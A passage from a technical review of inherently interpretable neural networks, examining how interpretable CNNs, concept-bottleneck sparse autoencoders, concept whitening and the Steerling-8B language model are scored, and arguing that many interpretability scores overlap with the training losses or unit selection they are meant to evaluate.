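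Zhang and colleagues call their cut-off of 0.2 stricter than Network Dissection's 0.04, arguing that parts need a tighter match than colours or textures. The two are hard to compare, since theirs applies to a single picture and Network Dissection's applies to a whole dataset. The parts were also broad. Birds had four: the head with the beak and eyes, the torso with the neck and wings, the legs, and the tail.

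Their second score, location instability, uses only the position of the peak. If a filter always peaks on the shoulder, the distance from its peak to the animal's head should vary little between pictures. The score, for which lower is better, is the standard deviation of that distance as a fraction of the picture's diagonal, averaged over filters and over landmarks such as the head, neck and torso. It uses the 100 pictures with the strongest responses.

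The table gives results on Pascal VOC Part, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of animals. Each network had to tell one kind of animal from everything else, and the figures are averages over six kinds. Each pair of figures gives the result for the ordinary network first, then the interpretable one.

| Network | Part score | Location instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
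| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.4% → 93.9% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.8% → 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.7% → 95.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.7% → 95.4% |

A part score of 0.770 means the average filter matched its best part in 77% of the pictures where that part was visible. Scores rose except for VGG-S on sheep, where the score fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

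Accuracy fell in all four networks, as is usually assumed to happen when networks are made more legible. For VGG-16 the error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. But accuracy rose when a single network had to tell all six animals apart, from 81.9% to 88.0% for VGG-M and from 89.7% to 91.6% for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make the rest of the learning easier.

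### How the mask can raise the part score

Zhang and colleagues computed the part score from the maps after masking. An ordinary network has no mask, so its score is computed from the full maps.

Suppose a horse's head covers 20 cells of a 14 by 14 map, and a filter fires on 6 of those cells and on 24 others scattered over the legs and background. The IoU is 6/44, or 0.14, which is too low to count as a match. If the filter's strongest cell is on the head, and a mask removes the 24 stray cells but keeps the 6, the IoU rises to 6/20, or 0.30, which counts as a match. The filter's weights and its response before the mask are unchanged.

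This example holds the activation threshold fixed. In the real procedure, the threshold comes from the masked maps, so 0.5% of positions pass it with or without a mask. That is about one cell per map on average, far fewer than 30, and the score treats each firing cell as a round region of the picture. The mask therefore changes which cells make up the 0.5%, rather than only removing stray activity.

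The mask can also raise the score without the filter learning anything. Suppose the threshold lets through two cells across two pictures. In the first picture, the filter's peak is 10 and the cell next to it is 9. In the second, the peak is 8. Without a mask, both cells come from the first picture, so the second cannot match. The mask multiplies the neighbouring cell by 0.71, lowering it to 6.4, so the two highest cells are now the two peaks. If both peaks are on the head, and the region around one cell is large enough to match it, the match rate rises from one of the two pictures to both.

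A mask could also lower the score, for instance by cutting a large torso down to a fragment. The examples show that the comparison is unequal, but not how large the effect is.

Location instability avoids this problem because the mask leaves the peak where it was. However, the score still improves when a filter has a single peak, which the loss encourages. If a filter responds almost equally to heads and legs, its strongest cell will jump between them from one picture to the next. Suppressing the weaker response steadies the peak. The metric and the loss overlap only partly, since a filter with one clean peak per picture could still move between parts, and the loss would not penalise it.

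### What the result has in its favour

The interpretable CNN is a less circular case than some, because its training used no part labels and the people who outlined the parts knew nothing about its filters. The mask's position also depends on the filter's own peak, not on the labelled part. If a filter peaks on a leg, the mask preserves its response there, and the filter is not counted as detecting the head.

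The mask also narrows what the network uses. Later layers receive only the masked map, so activity elsewhere cannot affect the answer except by moving the peak. It is therefore reasonable to score the mask's output if the filter and its mask are regarded as one component. On that view, the 24 stray cells in the example are not part of the unit, just as the negative values that an ordinary network sets to zero are not.

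This defence covers how the network could use the filter, but it gives less support to a person's predictions about the filter. The filter and mask together output only the activity near the filter's strongest response. If the filter responds to heads and legs alike, the mask hides the legs in one picture and the head in the next. A person who has learned to call it a head filter will be wrong about the second picture. Zhang and colleagues ran no human studies, which would be needed to test whether compact activity helps people understand a filter.

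### Separating the loss from the mask

A simple check would be to apply the same mask to an ordinary network just before scoring it. If AlexNet's score rose from 0.348 most of the way to 0.654, the mask would account for most of the gain, but if the score barely moved, the objection would be much weaker. One could also score the interpretable CNN before its mask is applied, to see how much the filters themselves had changed. Neither the 2017 paper nor the longer journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), reports either test.

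The journal version does include two other controls. The original interpretable CNNs had one more convolutional layer than the ordinary networks they competed with, so Zhang and colleagues added an ordinary layer to the latter. They also trained networks with the mask but without the loss. These are the location instabilities on Pascal VOC Part, averaged over the six animals:

| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, extra layer | Mask only | Mask and loss |
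|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

In the top layer, the mask alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The loss, which was the paper's main contribution, added almost nothing, and in VGG-16 the average was slightly worse with it. Training with the mask must have changed where the peaks fell, because cropping a map during scoring does not move its peak. The peaks may have shifted because the top layer receives maps that the mask in the layer below has already cut down to one spot each.

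The loss had a larger effect in the first of the two interpretable layers of VGG-16, where location instability was 0.139 for the ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask and 0.126 with both the mask and the loss. On a second dataset with thirty kinds of animal, the figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118.

The extra layer also mattered, especially on a dataset of bird photographs. The ordinary VGG-16 had an instability of 0.137 on that dataset, adding an ordinary layer lowered it to 0.097, and the interpretable version reached 0.076. About two-thirds of the apparent gain from interpretability training therefore came from adding a layer. In the other three networks, the share was between 40% and 60%. The journal version repeats the 2017 part scores without this control and gives no part score for the mask alone. It is therefore unknown how much of the rise from 0.348 to 0.654 came from the loss,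 the mask or the extra layer.

Zhang and colleagues also measured purity, the share of a filter's activity that already lies inside the mask's region before the mask is applied. In VGG-16, purity was 0.566 with the loss and 0.370 without it, so the loss did change the filters. But purity measures almost directly what the loss rewards, so the increase is more a check on the training than evidence of understanding. After training with the loss, 43% of the activity in VGG-16 and 59% in VGG-S still fell outside the region, so the mask still had much to remove before the part score was computed.

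The loss also made filters more selective for their assigned animal. In VGG-16 networks trained to recognise several animals, filters' peak activity averaged 948.9 on their own animal and 81.5 on others, a ratio of about 12 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 without the loss. A related test measured how well a single filter's strongest activation could separate birds from random pictures. The average filter was right 82.4% of the time in the VGG-16 trained with the loss and 72.1% in the ordinary one. Here too, the loss rewards filters for picking out the category, but the gain shows that single filters carried more usable information.

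The researchers in the 2019 study named the filters' parts themselves, without outside raters. Their labels don't always fit the description of the networks as mostly encoding heads. They assigned 75% of the horse filters to the torso and 56% of the cat filters to the eyes. They also acknowledged limits in their scores. Many filters respond to regions without a name, such as the head and neck together, which the part score handles badly. Location instability doesn't work for an animal like a snake, whose head and tail aren't a fixed distance apart. They called the choice of metric an open problem.

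A follow-up paper, *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), estimated how much each filter contributes to a classification. It trained filters with the same loss, labeled the part each one responds to by hand, and approximated the network's output for each image as a weighted sum of filter activities. It could then report, for example, that a head filter contributed 2.32% to a classification. The weights come from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes in activity. This is closer to measuring a filter's causal role than IoU is, but it doesn't test what happens when the filter is switched off.

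### Grouping filters and tying them to classes

Later designs dropped the mask and changed the property they trained for. Each also brought its own score. The table summarises the best-documented ones.

| Work | What training rewards | Main interpretability scores | People or interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One peak, one category | Part score, location instability | Neither |
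| Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) | Filters that serve one or a few classes | Mutual information with classes, IoU with objects | Removal of a class's filters |
| Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) | Groups of filters that fire together | Inconsistency and diversity against part labels | Neither |
| Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) | Clusters of filters that can classify alone | Accuracy with a cluster alone, mutual information | Removal of a class's filters |

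*Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen and colleagues) objected that the earlier filters could only represent parts in "ball-like areas", which follows from the shape of the templates. Its loss sorts the filters into groups and rewards high correlation between maps within a group and low correlation between groups. A group can then respond to a region of any shape, such as the sky behind a bird.

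They scored inconsistency by how widely a filter's firing pixels spread over different labelled parts, and diversity by how much of the picture the filters cover. At equal diversity, their filters were more consistent than those of ordinary and interpretable CNNs. But the training loss itself helps raise the diversity score, because it makes the filters in each group fire together, and a pixel counts as covered if at least a fifth of all filters fire there. Most of the single-category experiments used five groups, so an average group held exactly a fifth of the filters.

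Ordinary CNNs scored close to feature maps that the researchers had shuffled at random between pictures, so almost any structured filter will look good by comparison. This baseline is puzzling because Network Dissection finds many part and object detectors in ordinary networks. Either those detectors are too few to affect the average or the inconsistency score misses them.

Liang and colleagues, in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, tied filters to whole classes such as "plane". They learned a gate between 0 and 1 for each pair of filter and class. In some rounds of training, the gates for the picture's true class multiplied the filters' activity and shut most filters off. The network still had to classify the picture correctly, and a penalty kept the gates sparse. All testing took place without gates, so this design avoids a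 problem with the interpretable CNN, whose maps were scored just after a mask had trimmed them.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the average filter's mutual information with its best class rose from 0.112 to 0.160, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. That score closely follows what the gates reward, so the removal test is more informative. Deleting the filters tied to planes left the network unable to recognise planes, whereas an ordinary network still could after losing the tenth of its filters that planes activated most. Training had rewarded the network for classifying planes with the plane filters alone, but had not directly required it to fail without them, so it could still have recognised planes after the deletion.

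### When the trained score and the removal test disagree

*PICNN*, by Guo and colleagues, extends the idea by giving each class its own cluster of filters. The network classifies each picture twice, once with all its filters and once with a single cluster, and training lowers both errors. The paper includes the clearest demonstration in this line of work that a score similar to the training loss can fail to measure what matters.

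In an early version, the second loss quickly dropped to zero for the wrong reason. The true label decided which cluster of filters stayed on, so the classifier could get the answer from which filters were active, without using the picture. Guo and colleagues fixed this by letting the network's own prediction choose the cluster.

They then reported accuracy with one cluster alone and accuracy with that cluster removed. Accuracy with the cluster alone is nearly the same quantity as the second loss on new pictures. On CIFAR-10, they compared two ways to make the choice of filters trainable, a standard technique called Gumbel-Softmax and their own technique based on random sampling.

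| Measure | Gumbel-Softmax | Their sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all filters | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy with the class's cluster alone | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Mutual information with classes | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy without the class's cluster | 91.0% | 33.3% |

The two networks look equally interpretable in the first three rows, but removing filters shows that they work quite differently. Under Gumbel-Softmax, a class's filters are enough to recognise it, but the network hardly needs them because other filters can do the same job. Reading the cluster's label as "the filters that recognise planes" would therefore be badly misleading. With the other technique, the network does depend on the filters that the label describes.

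The comparison with an ordinary network is less convincing. That network's accuracy stayed at 95.0% without the cluster, but its clusters were random, and removing a random set of filters seldom does much harm. Liang and colleagues used a fairer baseline, removing the filters that the class activates most. The method also reduced accuracy more as the number of classes grew, from 75.5% to 72.4% with 100 classes and from 61.9% to 55.5% with 200.

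Guo and colleagues also tested the two earlier designs. In their tests, the class-specific gates lowered mutual information on CIFAR-10 from 0.191 to 0.132, where Liang and colleagues had found a rise. The same reversal occurred on two other datasets. Guo and colleagues used different networks, and their gated network reached only 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it may have trained poorly. Still, the original gain is weak support for a general claim, since it reversed when another group tested the gates on a different network.

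Shen and colleagues' design did worst on this score, at 0.067, though it had come first on its own score. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since parts such as legs can belong to several classes, but it does show that "interpretable" means quite different things in different papers. Each design does best on a score that resembles its own training loss, so choosing between them requires a test that none of them was trained for.

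### Recent work on the same idea

Researchers have continued to use Shen and colleagues' network as a base for further training. *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) reweights each training image according to how consistent the network's explanations of it are, and reports both mean IoU and accuracy. IoU is close to the original type of score.

Some researchers now modify filters after training instead of training them with an interpretability loss. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a channel in a ResNet-50 that responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Each concept activated the channel through a different pattern of activity in the previous layer. The researchers rearranged the weights to split the channel into two, one for each concept. Methods like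 this have no interpretability loss to exploit, but researchers could still choose channels or settings that happen to score well.

Other recent losses act on units outside CNNs. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds two regularisers to SAEs for image models and scores the units by monosemanticity and by how purely they respond to one class. SAEs trained on ImageNet stayed more monosemantic than the baseline on Open Images in nearly every setting. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't come from memorised examples, but it doesn't show whether the units are easier for people to predict or more important to the model.

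In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) apply the preference for compact activity to the space of inputs instead of the picture. A sparse unit fires on few inputs, but those inputs may be unrelated. Their loss therefore penalises both the spread of the inputs that activate a unit and the spread of the units that an input activates. Applied to word representations in the language model BERT, it produced units that responded to years, kinship terms and place names, whereas only forbidding negative activity produced almost no such units.

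This loss resembles the MonoSemanticity score, but it measures similarity by distances inside the network being trained rather than with an outside model. The network can reduce those distances by changing its own representations, so agreement with human categories is harder to achieve than a low loss.

*CFM* (2026) describes a vision model built from named concepts and scores it by comparing each concept's map with segments that people have outlined. It keeps the strongest pixels in each map until they account for 90% of the concept's total activity. A filter therefore cannot pass on its few highest peaks alone, as it can when only the top 0.5% of positions count. Applying a mask before scoring would still help a filter pass, because the 90% would then be taken only from the activity the mask had left.

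## When training and scoring use related concept models

Zhang and colleagues could check their filters against animal parts that people had outlined by hand. Most concepts have no such outlines, so researchers often use CLIP's ratings instead, both to set how active a unit should be on each picture during training and to score the trained units. When one version of CLIP supplies the training targets and another does the scoring, units can score well by reproducing mistakes that the two versions share.

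Suppose ten test pictures include four dogs and two wolves, and both versions of CLIP label the wolves as dogs. A unit that copies CLIP fires on all six, so its IoU with the grader's labels is 1. A unit that fires only on the four real dogs gets 4/6, or 0.67. The first unit scores higher, even though its label would mislead a person who trusted it.

### From a grading score to a training loss

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted to build concept bottlenecks without paying people to label concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3 which features help to recognise each class, had CLIP rate every training picture for each feature, and trained one unit per feature to follow the ratings. The loss was

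$$L = -\sum_i \frac{\bar q_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar p_i^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_i^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar p_i^{\,3} \rVert}$$

Here $q_i$ lists unit $i$'s activity on all the pictures, and $p_i$ lists CLIP's ratings of those pictures for the unit's concept. The bar means each list is rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each entry is then cubed, so a picture three standard deviations above average counts as 27, and a picture one standard deviation above counts as 1. The fraction therefore depends mostly on the pictures with the strongest responses. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the two cubed lists are proportional.

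Oikarinen and colleagues designed this loss function as a new similarity measure for CLIP-Dissect that training can optimise. They also deleted any unit whose similarity stayed below 0.45 on validation pictures. Neither step was a problem for their main result, which was about accuracy. Their model classified 72.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network with a similarly sparse last layer. The loss becomes a problem when someone trains with it and then cites a higher CLIP-Dissect score as evidence of interpretability.

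### How the CB-SAE is built

Kulkarni and colleagues used this loss to train part of their Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoder (CB-SAE). They began with an ordinary SAE of 65,536 units, trained on activations from the version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses to process images. They kept the 30,000 units with the highest combined CLIP-Dissect and steering scores.

Deleting more than half the units makes an SAE worse at reproducing CLIP's activity. The original SAE also lacked units for many concepts a user might want, covering only 72.8% of a list of 4,729 concepts related to ImageNet. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore added about 2,200 units, one for each listed concept that the retained units did not cover.

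They trained the new units with three losses and kept the retained units frozen. The first loss rewards accurate reproduction of CLIP's activity. The second is the cubed similarity, with targets from a small version of CLIP (ViT-B/16), and shapes how the new units read that activity. The third, meant to help with steering, sends the reproduced activity back through the new units and rewards them if the right concepts can still be read from it.

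They then graded all the units on ImageNet's validation pictures, using a larger CLIP (ViT-L/14) and CLIP-Dissect's usual formula. They also ran two versions of the steering test, which compares LLaVA's one-word answer with the label of the unit they had forced. In the unit-vector version, they set all other units to zero. In the white-image version, the other units kept the values they have for a blank picture. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

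| Score | Original SAE | CB-SAE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.154 | 0.244 | +58% |
| MonoSemanticity | 0.517 | 0.556 | +8% |
| Steering, unit vector | 0.198 | 0.261 | +32% |
| Steering, white image | 0.203 | 0.250 | +23% |

The headline gain of 32.1% in interpretability is the average of the first two scores over three models, but those scores rose by very different amounts. CLIP-Dissect, the score closest to the training loss, rose by 50% to 59%, while MonoSemanticity rose by 8% to 10%.

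The headline steering gain of 14.5% appears to contain an arithmetic error. It averages gains of 27.5%, 14.0% and 2.1% for the three models, but the 14.0%, for LLaVA-MORE, looks like the sum of two gains rather than their average. That model's two steering scores rose from 0.179 to 0.192 and from 0.177 to 0.189, an average gain of 7.0%. Using 7.0% instead makes the overall gain about 12.2%.

The 8% change in MonoSemanticity is also hard to interpret. For a similar SAE, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports an average score of 0.18 using DINOv2 to measure image similarity and 0.59 using a version of CLIP. The baseline of 0.517 suggests that Kulkarni and colleagues either used a CLIP model or rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1. In both cases, CLIP's original units would score about 0.5, so the useful part of the scale starts near 0.5 and the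 8% figure understates the change. If they used a CLIP model, the score is also less independent of the training than it seems.

### How much of the gain came from deleting units

Kulkarni and colleagues also report the scores for each group of units, which makes it possible to separate selection from training.

| Group | Units | CLIP-Dissect | Steering, unit vector | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
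| Discarded | 35,536 | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 30,000 | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New | about 2,200 | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | about 32,200 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Deletion alone raised the average CLIP-Dissect score from 0.154 to 0.238, about nine tenths of the total gain of 0.090. The new units added the remaining 0.006. For steering, deletion alone raised the average by more than the total gain, because the new units lowered it slightly. Ignoring the worst 35,536 units of the original SAE would have given almost the same scores without further training.

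Another experiment confirms that selection strongly affects the results. When Kulkarni and colleagues chose units by steering score alone, the unit-vector steering score rose by 45% and the CLIP-Dissect score by only 8%. When they chose units by CLIP-Dissect alone, the CLIP-Dissect score rose by 51% and the steering score by 9%. Both versions included newly trained units, so even the smaller gains do not come from selection alone.

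Choosing by CLIP-Dissect alone gave a final CLIP-Dissect score of 0.233, lower than the 0.244 from choosing by both scores. This is puzzling, because keeping the highest scorers should give the highest average. The scores used for pruning may have come from different pictures or a different list of concepts than the final scores.

Kulkarni and colleagues switched off each unit of the original SAE in turn and measured how much worse the SAE became at reproducing CLIP's activity. On average, switching off a unit that was below average on both scores worsened the reproduction about four times as much as switching off one that was above average on both. Pruning by these scores therefore removes many of the units that matter most for reproducing CLIP's activity.

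CLIP classified ImageNet pictures correctly 73.8% of the time when it used the CB-SAE's reproduction of its activity, compared with 74.1% for the original SAE's. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report the accuracy after pruning alone, so it is unclear how much the new units restored. Still, an SAE with half as many units, nearly the same accuracy and a unit for each concept the user asked for is a practical improvement, though the 32.1% figure does not measure any of these properties.

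### What training did for the new units

The new units have the highest CLIP-Dissect score of any group, 0.323, but they steer less well than the retained units, at 0.231 against 0.263. The retained units were chosen partly because they steered well, and the new ones had to cover concepts that the retained units had missed, so this gap does not show that training for concept match harms steering. The new units steer about 17% better than the average unit of the original SAE, which scored 0.198.

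The effect of training is easier to see in a version with no SAE, for which Kulkarni and colleagues trained a unit for every concept on the list and pruned none by score. The CLIP-Dissect score doubled, from 0.154 to 0.308, and the unit-vector steering score rose by 20%, from 0.198 to 0.238. Training on CLIP's ratings therefore seems to produce units that affect LLaVA's answers in roughly the intended way, although the effect is much smaller than the CLIP-Dissect score suggests. Adding the loss designed for steering to the full CB-SAE improved steering by only 2.9%.

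Even this 20% may partly reflect better labels, because mislabelled units seem to get low steering scores. A unit that comes to match CLIP's representation of a concept more closely is more likely to get the right label, and its steering score can then rise even if it affects the answer no more strongly than before.

Kulkarni and colleagues avoided these labels in their tests on UnCLIP, a model that generates a new picture from an existing one. Because steering UnCLIP sometimes produced noisy pictures that a CLIP-like model could not judge reliably, they used DINOv2, which learned from pictures without text, to compare each generated picture with the 16 pictures that most activated the unit. Steering scores rose from 0.642 to 0.659 in the unit-vector test and from 0.654 to 0.664 in the white-image test, or by about 3% and 2%. These gains came after pruning that had favoured units with high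 steering scores. The most independent steering test therefore had the smallest gain, but this doesn't prove that labels inflated the LLaVA results, because the model and the scale are both different.

How well a concept steers one model also does little to predict how well it steers another. For 1,329 concepts that had new units in both the LLaVA and the UnCLIP versions, the two steering scores had a correlation of 0.06. The two models use different versions of CLIP and different layers, so the units were not identical. Still, a label such as "staircase" that works as a control in LLaVA may not work in UnCLIP.

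### Changing the grader

As a safeguard, Kulkarni and colleagues graded with a larger CLIP than the one that supplied the training targets. They also repeated the grading with other image-text models, for seven graders in total. The CB-SAE beat the original SAE by 51% to 58% with every grader, so the result does not depend on the quirks of one model. The small CLIP used for training gave a gain of 55%, in the middle of that range.

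However, the new units make up less than 7% of the CB-SAE, and most of the gain came from deleting original units. The comparison therefore mainly shows that all seven graders give low scores to the same units of the original SAE. Separate scores for each group of units under each grader would have shown whether the new units keep their advantage under models less closely related to their teacher, but the paper gives only overall averages.

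All seven graders also learned by matching pictures to text, so they may share mistakes, such as the one about wolves in the example. For LLaVA-1.5, the main grader is also the same version of CLIP whose activity the SAE reproduces. LLaVA-MORE provides some reassurance about this second overlap, because it processes pictures with DINOv2 instead of CLIP and its CLIP-Dissect score still rose by 50%.

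Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on CLIP-Dissect assigning accurate concepts, and they expect better image-text models to help. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but if the same model were used for both training and scoring, its remaining mistakes would still go unnoticed. Deleting whatever scores low would also still raise the average, even with a better scoring model.

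The risk of shared mistakes is real. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared concept labels from image-text models with expert labels on three datasets. Depending on the task, the two could differ considerably, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Bottlenecks trained on the automatic labels often still classified pictures correctly while relying on poor concepts. In one of their examples, a model wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to decide whether a celebrity is male, so its explanation is false even if its answer is right.

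Expert labels can be useful even when they cover only part of a dataset. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes a method that spreads a small number of expert labels to similar pictures, using an image-text model to measure similarity. It predicted concepts substantially more accurately than bottlenecks trained only on the image-text model's own labels, and its accuracy kept improving as experts added more labels. A small set of human labels could also show whether the 0.323 score of the CB-SAE's new units reflects the concepts themselves or only CLIP's representation of them.

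### Choosing units before scoring them

The CB-SAE paper reports the discarded units, so readers can at least see what effect selection had. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives no scores for the units left out.

Networks usually learn from an error signal that passes back through all the layers. A forward-forward algorithm trains each layer separately, rewarding strong activity on some inputs and weak activity on others. Tang and colleagues attached three such layers to CLIP's output. They assigned a group of units to each broad category of picture, and trained each group to respond strongly to pairs of pictures from its own category and weakly to mixed pairs. They hoped the units would specialise in finer distinctions within the category.

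To evaluate a unit, the researchers found the 20 pictures that activated it most and used CLIP to measure how similar those pictures were. In each layer, they kept the 20 units whose pictures were most similar. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, described every picture and wrote one sentence about what each unit's 20 pictures had in common. Two language models then judged from the descriptions whether that sentence applied to each picture. One judged that it applied to 82.9% of the pictures, and the other 82.4%. The figures cover 430 units, and the paper doesn't explain how 20 units per layer, with three layers and two datasets, add up to so many.

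These percentages would be high even if training had done very little. The pictures in each set had already been found similar using CLIP, and similar pictures are easy to describe in one sentence. The judges then checked the sentence against the same pictures it was written to describe. They saw no pictures that failed to activate the unit, so a description that was too broad could pass, as in the human check of Network Dissection's labels.

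A simple formula shows how far selection can lift an average. If the screening score and the final score both follow bell curves, then

$$\text{average of the selected units} = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,s$$

where $\mu$ is the average final score of all units, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores, and $s$ is how many standard deviations above average the selected units are on the screening score. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the correlation is 0.7. The top 20 are on average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean on the screening score, so their expected final score is 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.15 × 2.42, or about 0.80. These numbers are invented, but they show that 0.83 for selected units is compatible with a mediocre layer.

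A baseline would settle the matter, but the paper compares its interpretability scores only with a threshold of 0.5 for a meaningful unit, taken from a similar study. Tang and colleagues did not apply the same screening and scoring to a sparse autoencoder, to CLIP's own units or to an untrained copy of their module. The untrained copy would be especially informative, since Zhou and colleagues had found that even a rotated direction can look consistent when judged only by the images that activate it most strongly. The paper does compare the method's classification accuracy with that of four other methods.

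Reporting only the best unit is the most extreme kind of selection. The main table of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives the highest MonoSemanticity score in each layer, which reaches 1.00 for the widest SAEs. In one layer, a Matryoshka SAE with four times as many units as CLIP's layer had a best score of 0.87 and an average of 0.23. With 64 times as many units, the best score was 1.00 but the average was 0.18. A wider SAE has more chances to produce one high-scoring unit. The appendix reports the averages, and they are far above the 0.01 of CLIP's original units, so the basic claim that SAEs raise this score holds.

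### Concept whitening

Using human labels for both training and scoring would remove the dependence on CLIP, but the two could still overlap. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) is a useful example because it includes several kinds of test, some much more independent of the training than others.

The rotation experiment showed that turning a layer's axes can change how well single units match concepts without changing what the layer can distinguish. Concept whitening deliberately uses this freedom to choose the axes. It replaces batch normalisation at one layer of a network with two steps. The first, whitening, centres and rescales the activity and mixes the units so that no two are correlated. If each picture is a point in space, whitening makes an elongated cloud of points round. This helps because two unrelated concepts can lie in nearly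 the same direction in an elongated cloud.

A round cloud stays round however it is turned, so the second step can choose any rotation. It looks for axes $q_1, \dots, q_k$, at right angles to one another, that maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^{T}\, \psi(x)$$

where $X_j$ is a set of $n_j$ pictures of concept $j$ and $\psi(x)$ is the whitened activity on picture $x$. In words, pictures of airplanes should on average have high values on the airplane axis. The rotation is updated after every 20 batches of ordinary training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it. In networks that recognise scenes, adding concept whitening changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

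Several of the tests mainly confirm that this training worked. The axes were almost uncorrelated, which whitening enforces directly. Concepts were also better separated, as measured by the similarity between pictures of different concepts divided by the similarity between pictures of the same concept. Chen and colleagues found that this ratio fell from 0.94 in an ordinary network to 0.35 with whitening. It was 0.85 in a network trained to classify the same concepts without whitening, which suggests that the measure depends more on whitening than on how well a network recognises concepts.

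A more informative test used new pictures and measured how often one showing a concept had a higher value on that concept's axis than one showing something else. Near the top of the network, this happened 99% of the time for airplanes, 97% for people and 91% for beds. The axes generally beat both the best single filter of an ordinary network and directions found after training. But the test used the same kind of human labels as the training, so it shows only that the axes match those concepts on new pictures. The comparison with directions found after training may also have been uneven, because Chen and colleagues fitted those directions to distinguish cropped pictures of an object from whole scenes, then tested them on distinguishing the object from other cropped objects.

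Chen and colleagues' most independent test measures whether the network uses an axis. They shuffled the axis's values among the test pictures and divided the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means that the network does just as well without the correct values. Shuffling the airplane axis made the network worse at recognizing airfields but not bedrooms. The alignment step does not guarantee this result, although they chose the scene classes for their obvious links to the concepts.

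The same test gave a less favourable result for a network trained to identify malignant skin lesions in photographs. Chen and colleagues aligned one axis with patients under 20 and another with lesions at least 10 mm across. The age axis matched its concept better than the directions found by other methods did, but its ratio was about 1, so the network was not relying on it. The size axis mattered more than most of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis had no assigned concept, so an explanation based only on the labelled axes would have missed it. Judging from the pictures that activated it most, it seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also consider important.

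Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues later tested concept whitening with a score that the method's designers had not used, in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). They trained small models to predict every concept from each learned unit, and then from each concept's true label. If the "square" unit reveals more about colour than the true label "square" does, the unit is impure. Their score also counts missing information, and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

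Ordinary concept bottlenecks were consistently the purest. Concept whitening was about as impure as methods that had no concept labels, and sometimes more so. Uncorrelated axes can still carry information about one another, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. The test used simple generated data, including pictures of geometric shapes, so the ranking may differ for photographs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when two concepts usually appear together in photographs, as airplanes and sky do, forcing their axes to be uncorrelated can make both fit their concepts less well.

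## Language models whose training losses serve as interpretability scores

Concept whitening named a few axes in one layer of an image classifier. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, did something similar to a language model on a much larger scale. Its Steerling-8B has a unit for each of 33,732 named concepts, with the units placed just before the step that chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company's February announcement, describes a model whose generated tokens can each be traced to its input, its training data and concepts people understand.

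The technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in August. Two of its four interpretability scores are training losses measured on new text, and reducing another training loss raises a third score. At the end of the main training run, the model scored close to the later, improved version on three of the four measures, but the researchers could not reliably steer it with its own concepts.

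### How the concept module splits a prediction

Steerling is trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the rest of the text. For each hidden token, the layers of the network produce a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. For each possible token $y$, the last step multiplies the numbers in $h$ by a set of weights $W_y$ and adds up the products to get the token's logit. The model assigns higher probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

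The concept module comes just before this last step and writes $h$ as a sum of three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

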